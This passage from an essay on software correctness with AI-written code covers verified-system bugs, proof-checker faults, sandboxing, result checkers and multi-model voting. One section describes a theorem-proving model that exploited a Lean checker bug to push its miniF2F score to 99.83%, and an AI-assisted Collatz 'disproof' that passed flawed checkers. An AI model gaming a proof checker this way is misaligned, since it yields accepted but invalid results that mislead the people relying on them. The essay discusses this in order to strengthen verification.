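A correctness proof of a program doesn't cover the operating system or hardware it runs on. Even if lean-zip decompresses a file correctly, the operating system may fail to save it, as in the fsync cases. The processor can also miscalculate, as the faulty core at Meta did.

#### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

A distributed system consists of programs on several computers that work together over a network. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues studied systems that three research projects (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) had built with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

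Most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. The others were in specifications and verification tools. None were in the protocols, the rules for how the computers coordinate, which were the hard part and the main subject of the proofs.

These results qualify de Moura's argument that if each component has a proof against a shared specification, the combination is automatically correct. That may be true where both sides of a connection have such proofs, but a verified program eventually has to exchange data with something that has no such proof.

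### When a model searches for acceptance

Repeated attempts don't make a proof less reliable as long as the checker never accepts an invalid one. If it sometimes does, more attempts make it more likely that an invalid proof will be accepted, just as more attempts at passing a set of tests make it more likely that an incorrect program will pass.

Suppose one in a million attempts to prove some false statement happens to hit a fault in the checker. A person who makes a hundred attempts has a 0.01% chance of hitting it. For a model that makes ten million, the chance is

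1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷) ≈ 99.995%.

A person who wants to know whether a statement is true would probably be suspicious of a strange proof, but a model rewarded for every accepted proof has no incentive to be. Training makes rewarded behavior more common, including exploiting a fault in the proof checker. If the fault lets the model prove a contradiction, the model can use it to prove any other statement.

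Gittis (2025) describes a similar case in *Potential tactic bug*. He was training a model to prove theorems in Lean, and its score on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, jumped to 99.83%. All the proofs exploited the same bug. In the example he posted, the proof begins with the goal of showing that 2 is less than itself, and Lean's display then shows nothing left to prove.

#### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

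The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, but on July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that passed Lean's official checker.

skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes de Moura's account of what went wrong. The official checker skipped one part of certain type definitions, so an invalid expression could hide there. An ordinary user was unlikely to run into this, because another part of Lean catches the invalid expression before it reaches the checker. Exploiting the fault took a program that sent the definition directly to the checker.

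The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker. That version examined the part that the official checker skipped, but an unrelated bug let it accept the hidden expression. The nanoda bug had been reported and fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

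If two checkers each miss one honest mistake in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both miss the same mistake only once in a million. That calculation doesn't apply when an author deliberately writes one proof that exploits a fault in each checker.

Models are now good at finding such faults. Lean's (2026) notes on version 4.32.1 credit a checker bug to Patrick Hulin and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another he had found with the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits for it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

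### How to strengthen the guarantee

#### Auditing axioms and separating the checker

Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on. For the false proof of Fermat's theorem, the list contains an extra axiom from `native_decide`, which shows that the proof relies on the compiler being correct. Hatfield (2026), who had a model attempt 297 open mathematical problems, checks the axioms and bans 19 terms from the proofs, including `sorry`, which marks a missing step.

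Rute (2025) estimates that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He also warns that contradictory assumptions placed before a theorem make it vacuous, as a specification can be. A reader therefore has to check both the theorem's statement and the list of axioms, but neither check reveals a fault in the proof checker.

Lean proofs can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file. If such a program runs in the same process as the checker, it may be able to interfere with the checker's memory. The Rocq forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* describes the same weakness. Faulty tactics do no harm in Rocq as long as they can't corrupt its memory, but a user can corrupt it.

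Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for checking proofs from possibly dishonest authors. The bug that Hulin found required the malicious program to run in the checker's process, and it didn't affect Comparator. This kind of isolation is useful because it protects the checker from what it is checking. But it couldn't stop the Collatz disproof, because the checker itself was wrong. Lean's (2026) notice about that bug confirms that the disproof worked even with Comparator.

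#### Independent checkers

A separately written checker often catches what the official one misses. nanoda is written in Rust, and another checker, lean4lean, in Lean. They did not do equally well on the faults in the official checker:

| Fault in the official checker | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped part of a type definition (the Collatz disproof) | Didn't have the fault, but an old version accepted the disproof through another bug | Had the same fault |
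| Misjudged whether an expression was a proposition | Accepted the false proof | Probably didn't have the fault |
| Gave answers that depended on earlier comparisons | Caught both exploits | No result in Lean's notes |
| Used freed memory after a count overflowed | Unaffected | At risk, because it needs Lean's runtime |

lean4lean shared the first fault because its developers had copied that part of its design from the official checker. Checkers give more protection if they have different designs, languages and supporting libraries, and people who rely on them need current versions of each.

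Lean's developers have also added safeguards to the official checker. It now rechecks some of the rules it generates, and by default it rejects numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes.

#### Verification witnesses

Verifiers that rely on a solver, such as Dafny, usually don't produce a complete proof for a second checker to examine. A verification witness can partly make up for this. It is a file in which a verifier records the main evidence for its verdict so that a different tool can confirm it.

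If the verifier finds a program correct, the witness usually contains loop invariants. For the bill splitter, it would include the formula for the running sum of the shares, which the second tool would only have to check, not find. If the verifier finds a bug, the witness describes a path to the failure, such as the one the program takes when splitting a bill of 10,000 cents among three people, which the second tool can follow. Both tools could still make the same error in modeling the programming language, and neither would detect a bad specification.

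#### Fuzzing the unproved parts

Testers of a verified program can focus on the parts that haven't been proved correct. In lean-zip, the archive parser was an obvious target because it reads untrusted files and no theorems had been proved about it. kirancodes compares the result with tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler. Researchers tested CompCert with randomly generated programs and found bugs in the unverified part that reads the source code, but none in the verified optimizations.

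### How much the proof still helps

Defenders of proof can point out that 105.8 million runs produced no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. The C version of zlib has a worse record. zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists several recent fixes for memory errors, including one for a function that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte space.

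The comparison favors lean-zip for reasons other than its theorem, though. Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs, and Claude credited the language's type system when it assessed the code. People have also spent much longer looking for bugs in the C library. The theorem rules out a different failure, in which a file under the size limit comes back altered without a crash. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes and memory errors would miss this kind of error.

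Proof also reduces how much people have to read. CC cites a paper on the tool Lean Atlas for the claim that 95% to 99% of a proof needs no human review because the checker verifies it. Reviewers would then have 20 to 100 times less to read, by CC's admittedly naive calculation. They still have to read the theorem, its definitions and the unproved code. The bugs in lean-zip and most of those that Fonseca and colleagues found were in these parts.

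Once the splitting loop has been proved correct, the friends can stop looking for lost cents there and check the few lines that read amounts from the screen. If Ana types 12.5 and those lines convert it to 12 dollars and 5 cents, the program will correctly split 1,205 cents when the bill was 1,250.

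## Checking results as they leave the sandbox

The sandbox keeps the bill splitter away from Ana's other files, but Ben will still pay her whatever amount the balance file shows. Nearly every useful sandbox has to let results out, and a person or another program then acts on them. The recipient can check each result before using it, even without knowing how the program works, so such checks suit AI-written code that nobody has read.

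### Wrong values from a contained library

Firefox uses dozens of libraries, ready-made code from other developers, to decode images, sound, video and fonts. Attackers have often exploited bugs in these libraries to take over part of the browser. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues put several of the libraries into sandboxes, including the JPEG decoder libjpeg (*Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, 2020).

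A contained libjpeg can't write to the browser's memory, but Firefox's own code can, and it used numbers from libjpeg to calculate where to write. Suppose a picture is 800 pixels wide and 100 pixels high. Firefox sets aside space for 80,000 pixels and finds the start of a row by multiplying the row number by 800. If an attacker takes over libjpeg with a malicious picture, they can make it return 5,000 as the next row number. Firefox then writes a row of pixels chosen by the attacker at position 4,000,000, far outside that space, where it may overwrite other data.

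Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, in which a program that lacks the authority to do something gets an authorized program to do it. Here libjpeg stayed within its sandbox and only returned a number.

*The Road to Less Trusted Code* (Garfinkel, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes how the researchers first tried to add the missing checks by hand to the hundreds of Firefox functions that use libjpeg. They kept finding checks they had overlooked, so they gave up and built a tool called RLBox.

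### How RLBox finds the missing checks

RLBox relies on C++ types, the labels that tell the compiler what kind of value a variable holds. It works like this:

1. Every value that comes out of the sandbox gets a "tainted" type. A whole number from libjpeg becomes a tainted whole number.
2. Firefox's code may do harmless things with tainted values, such as adding two of them, but the result is tainted too.
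3. If a programmer uses a tainted value to choose a position in a list or to decide which code runs next, the compiler reports an error.
4. To remove the error, the programmer writes a validator, a short function that checks the value and returns it as an ordinary number.

RLBox automatically checks that any memory address from the sandbox points to the sandbox's own memory. The browser and the library share some memory, so RLBox can also copy a number into the browser's own memory before the validator checks it, much as Sandlock's supervisor does with network addresses.

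A validator can protect the browser from a bad row number in two ways. It can check that the row starts between positions 0 and 79,200, which leaves room for 800 pixels. Or it can check that the row number is within the height of the picture, as libjpeg's documentation specifies.

The six libraries in the study each needed between 2 and 14 validators, averaging 2 to 4 lines. Security reviewers can concentrate on those few lines, but they have to read them carefully because RLBox can force a programmer to write a validator but can't verify that it checks the right thing.

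#### A safe picture can still be wrong

If libjpeg reports row 7 when it has decoded row 8, the number passes validation and the picture comes out wrong. Narayan and colleagues left the pixels unchecked in Firefox for speed, which is safe for the browser because any byte is a valid brightness or color. They think an attacker who controls an image decoder can at worst change how images display.

An incorrectly decoded image may harm someone who relies on it. If Ana opens a photo of a restaurant bill and the decoder makes 10,000 look like 1,000, she will enter the wrong amount.

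Wrong output does more damage if the browser treats it as instructions. Firefox uses zlib to decompress web pages, including the JavaScript in them. A hijacked zlib could replace that JavaScript with another program, which the browser would then run. Garfinkel and colleagues accept this limit on their method, writing that "some components must be correct, not just isolated" and giving the browser's JavaScript compiler as an example.

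In *Sandboxing*, Kelly and Fuh confine a compression library even more tightly, so that it can only read its input, write its output and exit. A hijacked library could still replace "attack at dawn" with "surrender now" before compressing the message. Kelly and Fuh suggest that the calling program immediately decompress each result and compare it with the original input.

They also point out that a library could defeat this check if its compressor swapped the two messages and its decompressor swapped them back. The comparison would succeed, but a recipient using a correct decompressor would read "surrender now". The equation in lean-zip's main theorem would also hold for this pair of functions. A decompressor from a different developer would expose the swap.

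### Programs that check other programs' results

A validator establishes that a value can't harm the browser. A result checker goes further and tests whether the value is correct.

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, founded the theory of such checkers. Suppose a program P should compute a function f, and it has just returned P(x) for some input x. The checker may use random numbers and may run P on other inputs. It must behave as follows:

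- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with high probability.
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability.
- If P(x) is right but P is wrong on some other input, the checker may do either.

The last case allows for checkers that judge an answer by comparing it with the program's other answers. If one of the other answers is wrong, the checker may reject a correct answer.

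McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, argue that programs should make checking easier by returning a witness with each answer, meaning extra information that proves the answer correct. Suppose 40 guests have to sit at two tables, and no two people who have quarreled may share a table. A conventional program says only whether this is possible. A certifying program also returns one of two witnesses:

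- If the answer is yes, the witness is a seating plan.
- If the answer is no, the witness is a ring with an odd number of people, each of whom has quarreled with the next. For example, Ana has quarreled with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with Ana.

Neighbors in the ring have to sit at different tables, so the tables alternate. With an odd number of people, the last person ends up at the same table as the first, although those two have also quarreled. The checker only has to confirm that the quarrels are on the list and that the number of people in the ring is odd. Its users don't need to know how the program found the ring, or why such a ring exists whenever seating is impossible.

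McConnell and colleagues insist that the checker be simple and that users be able to understand why the witness proves the answer. They know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms. Two of the researchers, Mehlhorn and Näher, adopted the idea after a mistake in LEDA, their library of algorithms. In version 2.0, the function that decides whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines wrongly answered no for some networks. They corrected the function and made it return witnesses.

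A simple checker is also easier to prove correct than the program it checks. Rizkallah reports in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* that she and her colleagues had already verified several of LEDA's checkers. Unlike a proof about the program, a checker gives no assurance about future answers. But it can catch a wrong answer whatever the cause, including a compiler bug or a faulty processor, as long as the checker runs correctly.

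### Three checks worked out

#### A sorted list

A program can check that a list is in order by comparing each item with the next. It also has to check that the items are the same as before, since a sorting program could turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2. The checker could sort both lists and compare them, but it would then need its own sorting program.

UC Davis' *Lecture 11* describes a method that avoids sorting. If the original items are a₁ to a_N and the output items are b₁ to b_N, the checker picks a random number x and compares two products:

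P(x) = (x − a₁)(x − a₂)…(x − a_N)

Q(x) = (x − b₁)(x − b₂)…(x − b_N)

If the items are the same, the products are equal for every x, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. In the example, x = 10 gives 7 · 9 · 8 = 504 for the original list and 9 · 8 · 8 = 576 for the output, so the checker rejects it. P(x) − Q(x) is −(x − 1)(x − 2), so the checker would have missed the error only at x = 1 or x = 2.

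In general, if the items differ, P − Q is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most N − 1, so it has at most N − 1 zeros. If the checker picks x at random from M possible values, it misses the error with probability at most (N − 1)/M. For a million items and M = 10¹⁸, that is less than one in a trillion.

The check is even simpler if the sorting program also returns a witness, in this case each item's original position. The checker confirms that every position appears exactly once and that the input has that item there. McConnell and colleagues mention another solution, which combines checking with proof. If a sorting program moves items only by swapping two of them, and someone proves the short swapping function correct, the program can't lose or duplicate anything, so the checker only has to check the order.

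#### A split bill

For the restaurant bill, the checker checks that the three shares add up to 10,000 and that no two differ by more than one cent. It then recomputes each balance from the old balance, the payment and the share.

Checking the sum catches the version that drops the remainder, and recomputing Ben's balance, which gives −7,333, catches the version that overwrites last month's balances. Like the monitor in the containment argument, the checker needs its own record of the bill and the old balances.

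This checker is about as long as the splitter, so it saves the friends little work at first. But they can keep using it when a model rewrites the splitter, and it accepts any choice of who pays the extra cent.

#### A matrix product

Checking can also be much faster than computing. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices A and B with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications by the usual method, or a trillion if n is 10,000. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, found a much cheaper way to check whether a matrix C is the product AB:

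1. Choose a column r of n random numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two columns differ.

Each round takes three multiplications of a matrix by a column, or about 3n² steps. Take this small example, in which a semicolon separates the rows:

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), AB = (19 22; 43 50)

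Suppose the program returns 51 instead of 50 in the last place. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

One round therefore catches this error half the time. It does at least as well for every other error. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has some entry d that isn't zero, say in row i and column j. The number in row i of Dr is then

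d·rⱼ + s,

where s depends only on the other random numbers. Whatever s is, this can't be zero both for rⱼ = 0 and for rⱼ = 1, because the two results differ by d. At least one of the two equally likely values exposes the error, so a wrong product survives a round with probability at most 1/2.

If each round uses new random numbers, a wrong product passes all k rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. With 20 rounds, that is at most 1 in 1,048,576. For two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, the 20 rounds take about 6 billion steps, less than 1% of the work of the usual multiplication.

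The checker has to choose r after it receives C, because a malicious program that knew r in advance could return a wrong matrix that passes. The argument also assumes exact arithmetic, as UC Davis notes for its own version of the proof. Rounding makes the columns differ slightly even when C is as accurate as it can be, so the checker has to tolerate small differences and may miss small errors.

### When no cheap check exists

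Suppose a larger group wants to settle all its debts with as few payments as possible, and a program returns a list of payments. A checker can easily confirm that the payments bring every balance to zero. It can also confirm that the list has no more than n − 1 payments, which is always enough for n people. But nobody knows a quick way to confirm, for every large group, that no shorter list exists.

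For some yes-or-no questions, only one of the answers is easy to check. For example, a network is 3-connected if the rest stays connected whenever any two of its points fail. A program can show that a network isn't 3-connected by giving two points whose failure splits it, but to show that a network is 3-connected, it has to rule out every pair. When McConnell and colleagues wrote, programs could find the answer in time proportional to the size of the network, but the best methods that also produced a witness, meaning evidence that the answer can be checked against, took time proportional to the square of the number of points. Two researchers who programmed one of the fast methods found that it wrongly reported some networks as 3-connected, which is the answer that is harder to check.

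A checker may also be able to do little work only if it can report errors late. For example, a priority queue is a data structure that always returns the most urgent item it holds. A checker that catches every mistake immediately has to do about as much work as the queue itself. A checker can do less work, but it may then detect a mistake only after someone has acted on the wrong item.

### What to do after a rejection

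When a check rejects a result, the caller can't rely on the answer, although the answer may be right and only the witness wrong. The simplest response is to keep the old data and report an error. The caller also needs a time limit, because a contained program can run forever without returning anything to check.

Running the program again can help if a temporary hardware fault caused the error, but a bug in the bill splitter will usually give the same wrong shares. The friends could instead run the slow program that charges one cent at a time. Software engineers call this arrangement a recovery block, in which a test checks the main program's result and a second program takes over if the test fails.

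For some calculations, a caller can get the right answer from a program that is wrong on the very input in question. Computer scientists call this self-correction. Suppose a program multiplies numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by some fixed m, and it is wrong for 1% of all pairs. To find xy, the caller picks random numbers r and s from 0 to m − 1 and uses the identity

xy = (x − r)(y − s) + (x − r)s + r(y − s) + rs.

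It runs the program on each of the four products and adds the results itself. Each product multiplies a completely random pair of numbers, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 4%, even if the program always gets x times y wrong. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error much less likely. However, the method relies on an identity that holds for multiplication, and most programs have no such identity.

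### Running several programs and comparing them

If nobody can write a checker, the friends could ask for three separately written programs and go with the majority. Chen and Avizienis proposed this in 1978 under the name N-version programming. If each program fails on 1% of inputs and the failures are independent, at least two of three fail on the same input with probability

3 · 0.01² · 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

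Voting would then reduce failures by a factor of more than 30. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that versions fail independently in a 1986 experiment. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes and repeats it. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without talking to one another, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

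Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to coding agents, using 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million random inputs. But on 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. The task includes deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has radius 13. Models from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages, and some pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

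Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one bad program caused more than half of all failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs because two of their members shared a mistake. The experiment covers only one specification, which has been public for decades and may have been in the models' training data.

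Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming problems and 12 models. After they discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, the average reliability score across the problems was 0.88 for single programs and 0.91 for a vote among five. That gain is 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Asking the same model for an unconventional solution made little difference.

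No combination of models did better than the best single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98. A team that could run several models may therefore do better to find the best one and use it alone.

Some of the measured overlap may come from differences in test difficulty rather than shared mistakes. The calculation treats all tests within a group as equally hard, but if some inputs are harder than others, even unrelated programs will tend to fail on those. Nogueira and colleagues reduced this problem by analyzing ordinary and extreme inputs separately. They also read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that many shared a cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they used overall figures such as the size of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged. None of the 12 models is among today's strongest. The better models' failures overlapped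 less with those of other models, but were still far from independent. Newer models might therefore do better in a vote.

Voting also works only if the specification allows just one right answer. Otherwise, three correct bill-splitting programs could each charge the extra cent to a different person, and no two results would match. The programs can also agree on a wrong answer, as they would if all three treated Ana's refund as a separate bill when the friends wanted it tied to the dinner.

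The friends can get more protection by accepting an answer only if all three programs agree and looking into every disagreement themselves. Then only mistakes that all three share can go unnoticed. If they do have a checker, they can keep the other programs as spares and run the next one whenever the checker rejects an answer. If all the programs share a mistake, the friends then get no answer instead of a wrong one.

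## How much correctness different programs need

Specifying, testing, proving and checking a program all take work, and few programs justify all of it. There are two arguments that this may be less of a problem than it looks. If a sandbox contains the damage, most programs may not need to be correct. And if AI makes proofs easy to produce, nobody has to choose which programs to prove correct.

### A verified core and a sandboxed edge

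Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, makes a version of the first argument in his May essay *A shallow dive into formal verification*. He expects software to split into a secure core and an insecure edge. Programs at the edge run in sandboxes, with only the permissions they need. The core manages everything, and engineers keep it small and use what they gain from AI to make it more secure. He suggests that such cores could include at least part of the operating-system kernel, Ethereum itself and some hardware.

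Buterin expects AI to produce a lot of careless code. He thinks people should sometimes accept this, because a program with minor bugs is better than no program. The core still protects the user's data and money when an edge program fails, but the user can lose both if the core itself fails.

He thinks formal verification is most useful when the goal is much simpler than the code. One example is a STARK, a cryptographic certificate that a computation was done correctly. The software is very complex, but its main requirement is short. If the certificate is valid for program P, input x and output y, then P(x) = y, unless someone has broken the underlying cryptography.

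The bill splitter belongs at the edge, where the core can keep it away from Ana's photos. But the only record of Ben's 4,000-cent debt is in the splitter's own file. People likewise keep a teacher's grades or a shop's stock list only in an ordinary application's files. They also act on what these programs show them, and the core can't reverse their decisions.

Buterin concludes that people are free to trust badly written software with their assets and data, even if it may lose them. That is reasonable for someone who knows the risk and bears it alone. But Ben may not have chosen the program Ana uses, and patients don't choose their hospital's software.

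#### Moving the data into the core

One reply is to store important data in the core. De Moura wants engineers to rebuild SQLite, a small database found in every smartphone and browser, with proofs that a crash can't corrupt it and that no reader sees half of a transaction. Such a database would protect the coffee fund's records from a power cut, but it wouldn't stop the faulty splitter from overwriting Ben's old debt.

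To prevent that, the core also needs the rules for balances, like the well-formed transactions in Clark and Wilson's policy. An edge program could then only send the core a request to record that Ana paid 10,000 cents for three people, and the core would compute the shares and balances. Bugs in the charts and reminders couldn't change a balance directly. The edge program could still send the wrong amount, so the core would have to show Ana the bill and get her confirmation.

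This works for the bill splitter because it has few rules. If engineers did the same for payroll, grades and stock lists, the shared core would no longer be small. It seems more practical to give each application with important records its own small core and have the operating system keep these cores separate.

#### Backing the data up

The friends could also use backups. They would do better to have the core keep every bill in a list that the splitter can add to but not change than to rely on snapshots. They can then recompute the balances from that list. If Ana notices in June that the program went wrong in March, the friends can run a corrected splitter on the whole list without losing any bills.

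The list still has to contain the right amounts, and recomputing the balances doesn't return money that someone has already paid to the wrong person. The core-and-edge design can greatly reduce how much code has to be correct, but the part that remains differs between applications.

### Whether AI will make correctness cheap

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that companies rarely prove their software correct because, for most systems, the bugs are expected to cost less than the proof that would prevent them. By his figures, the proof of the seL4 kernel took about half a working day per line of code. At that rate, proving a 100-line bill splitter correct would take 50 working days, and that labor would cost far more than a group of friends would ever lose to the program's errors.

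AI reduces the work of writing proofs, and it also produces a lot of code that nobody wants to review by hand. Kleppmann expects models to write proofs without expert guidance within a few years. People could then stop looking at AI-written code, just as they don't look at the machine code that a compiler produces.

De Moura argues that proofs can also save time. A company that writes software for new chips now spends months testing and qualifying it, and he thinks a model that delivers the code with a proof could reduce this to hours. To make specifications easier to write, he suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct. The friends could use the program that charges one cent at a time as their specification, and a model could write a fast version and prove that both always give the same result.

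Kleppmann adds that bugs often harm users, while the developer would have to pay for the proof. Cheaper proofs only partly solve this problem, because a company that loses nothing from a bug has little reason to pay even a low price to prevent it.

#### Specifications, the physical world and old software

Zac Hatfield-Dodds has maintained Hypothesis, a widely used property-based testing library for Python. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he distinguishes between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and says the gaps between them cause problems for every formal method. He mainly criticizes claims that proofs can make AI systems safe, but he broadly supports using AI to develop verified software.

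Two of his arguments also apply to other programs. A neural network with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully, so nobody can prove much about the part of a program that contains one. And if a proof relies on a model of the physical world, someone has to show that the model is accurate enough, which may be as hard as the original problem.

*Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells a case from the 1980s that shows how a specification can go wrong when it refers to physical things. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was required to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. The engineers meant quantities such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant the values that the software set, such as the position of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened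 that valve, and the reactor overheated, even though a proof of correctness based on the programmers' reading would have succeeded.

Old software is also hard to check because often nobody has written down what it should do. De Moura mentions that Amazon used AI to modernize 40 million lines of COBOL, an old business programming language, for Toyota. A team can require the new program to behave exactly like the old one, but then the new program must keep the old bugs too.

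Other programs may even depend on those bugs. Shaw describes what happened when Lewis Binns, who works on software that measures wafers in chip factories, changed some data that his component collected for internal use. Other teams complained because they had been using the data without his knowledge. Fixing a bug could also cause errors if other programs had already compensated for it.

#### What recent results have changed

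In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof about the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), people worked with AI models to write the specifications, human experts reviewed every one, and AI agents wrote the proofs. The work took four weeks. As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, and the system proved that each altered version was insecure.

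The proof covers the compiled program for Arm processors, not the source code. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean, most of which connect the program's machine instructions to the specification. The agents flagged 1% of the codebase for human review.

UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the project covered parts of the protocol rather than the whole app, and that Google hasn't disclosed the cost. Earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation made the analysis faster. Inc. Russia separately reports that a university researcher and her colleagues built an AI tool that completed a verification project for the Signal protocol in half a day for under $500. A similar task had previously taken three specialists five months.

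These results strongly support Kleppmann's prediction about the cost of proofs. The proofs also cover the compiled program that runs, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They still rely on a formal description of the processor and of how Linux runs programs, which the agents also wrote.

The results somewhat weaken the objection about old software, because the researchers verified existing code without rewriting it in Lean. But most old business software lacks the unusually clear goals of a cryptographic protocol, and its developers haven't already verified parts of it, as Signal's had.

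AI may also help maintain old proofs. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes a proof he wrote seven years earlier that no longer passes the latest version of the prover, although the code is still correct. Repairing it would have taken him several days, so he gave the job to an AI agent. He found this particularly effective because the code already contained its specifications and much of the reasoning behind the proof. This is only one case, and his employer, AdaCore, sells verification tools.

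Specifications remain the main difficulty. Metz writes in the New York Times that designers can't anticipate everything people will do with an application. According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of the verification company Proofcraft warn that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security.

Buterin proposes stating what people want in several different ways and having a computer check that the statements agree. For example, each friend could list properties the splitter should have, and a conflict between two lists might reveal the disagreement about refunds. This should catch many mistakes, but not something everyone forgets. Buterin says that ten programs could be provably equivalent and still share a fatal flaw.

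Recent results do not solve the problems of faulty hardware or wrong entries, which Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, raises in the Inc. Russia report. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found more flaws in the code through its own tests. Wilson has an interest in selling tests, but his experience is consistent with the bugs that fuzzing found in lean-zip.

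### Fitness for purpose

In her July 2026 keynote, Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes that developers aim for justified confidence that a program is fit for its purpose, rather than treat correctness as all or nothing. They would choose the properties that matter for that purpose, which can include speed, security and ease of use as well as right answers. They would then decide how much confidence each property needs and find the least expensive combination of methods that provides it.

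She would replace the usual specification with what she calls a credential. Each entry in it names a property, a value, how credible the value is, and where it came from. Part of the bill splitter's credential might look like this:

| Property | Value | Credibility | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares add up to the bill | For every bill | Required without exception | The friends' specification |
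| Shares add up to the bill | For every group with at least one member | Very high | Proof in Dafny |
| New balances are right | No failures in 3,000 random tests | High | Property-based testing |
| Refunds are split as the friends want | Probably | Low | Ben's reading of the code |

The friends can see that they know least about refunds, so another hour of work is better spent on refunds than on a second proof about the shares.

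Shaw wants a "field guide" to help developers choose methods. It would list what each method can establish, what it costs, how much skill it takes and how much confidence it gives. Nobody has written one, and she presents it as an open problem. Combining the evidence may be harder, since there is no agreed way to add a "high" rating from a test to a "medium" from an expert. The weakest-link rule that Singh and colleagues propose is simple, but it gives no credit for having several independent pieces of evidence for the same claim.

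A company could also use "good enough" as an excuse for careless work. Shaw answers that her approach gives developers a new duty to decide how much confidence each application needs, whereas today they mostly ignore that full correctness is impractical. But she doesn't explain who would enforce that duty.

She seems too pessimistic about AI in one respect. She argues that people can make only probabilistic claims about language models' results, because the models work by statistical prediction. That is true of a program nobody has checked, but the code is fixed once a model has written it, and a proof about it is as strong as a proof about code a person wrote.

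### A photo filter, a bill splitter and a dose calculator

Shaw compares applications by the consequences of failure and by how likely a person is to notice a problem and step in. She adds that it is sometimes cheaper to detect and fix a problem than to prevent it, so it also matters how easily people can undo an error. Here is how three programs compare:

| | Photo filter | Bill splitter | Drug-dose calculator |
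|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | An ugly picture | Usually a little money, sometimes a quarrel | Failed treatment, injury or death |
| Chance of noticing it | High, because the user looks at the picture | Good for large errors, poor for small ones and forgotten debts | Uncertain, because a wrong dose can look plausible |
| Ease of undoing it | Easy if the original photo still exists | Fairly easy if the friends keep their bills | Often impossible once the patient has had the drug |

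A rough calculation shows how much these differences matter. Suppose people use a program N times a year, someone notices an error in time with probability d, and m unnoticed errors a year are acceptable. The program's error rate p then has to satisfy

N · p · (1 − d) ≤ m, so p ≤ m / (N(1 − d)).

By the 3/n rule from testing, about 3/p clean tests are needed to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than p. The first three columns of figures in this table are invented, and the last two follow from them:

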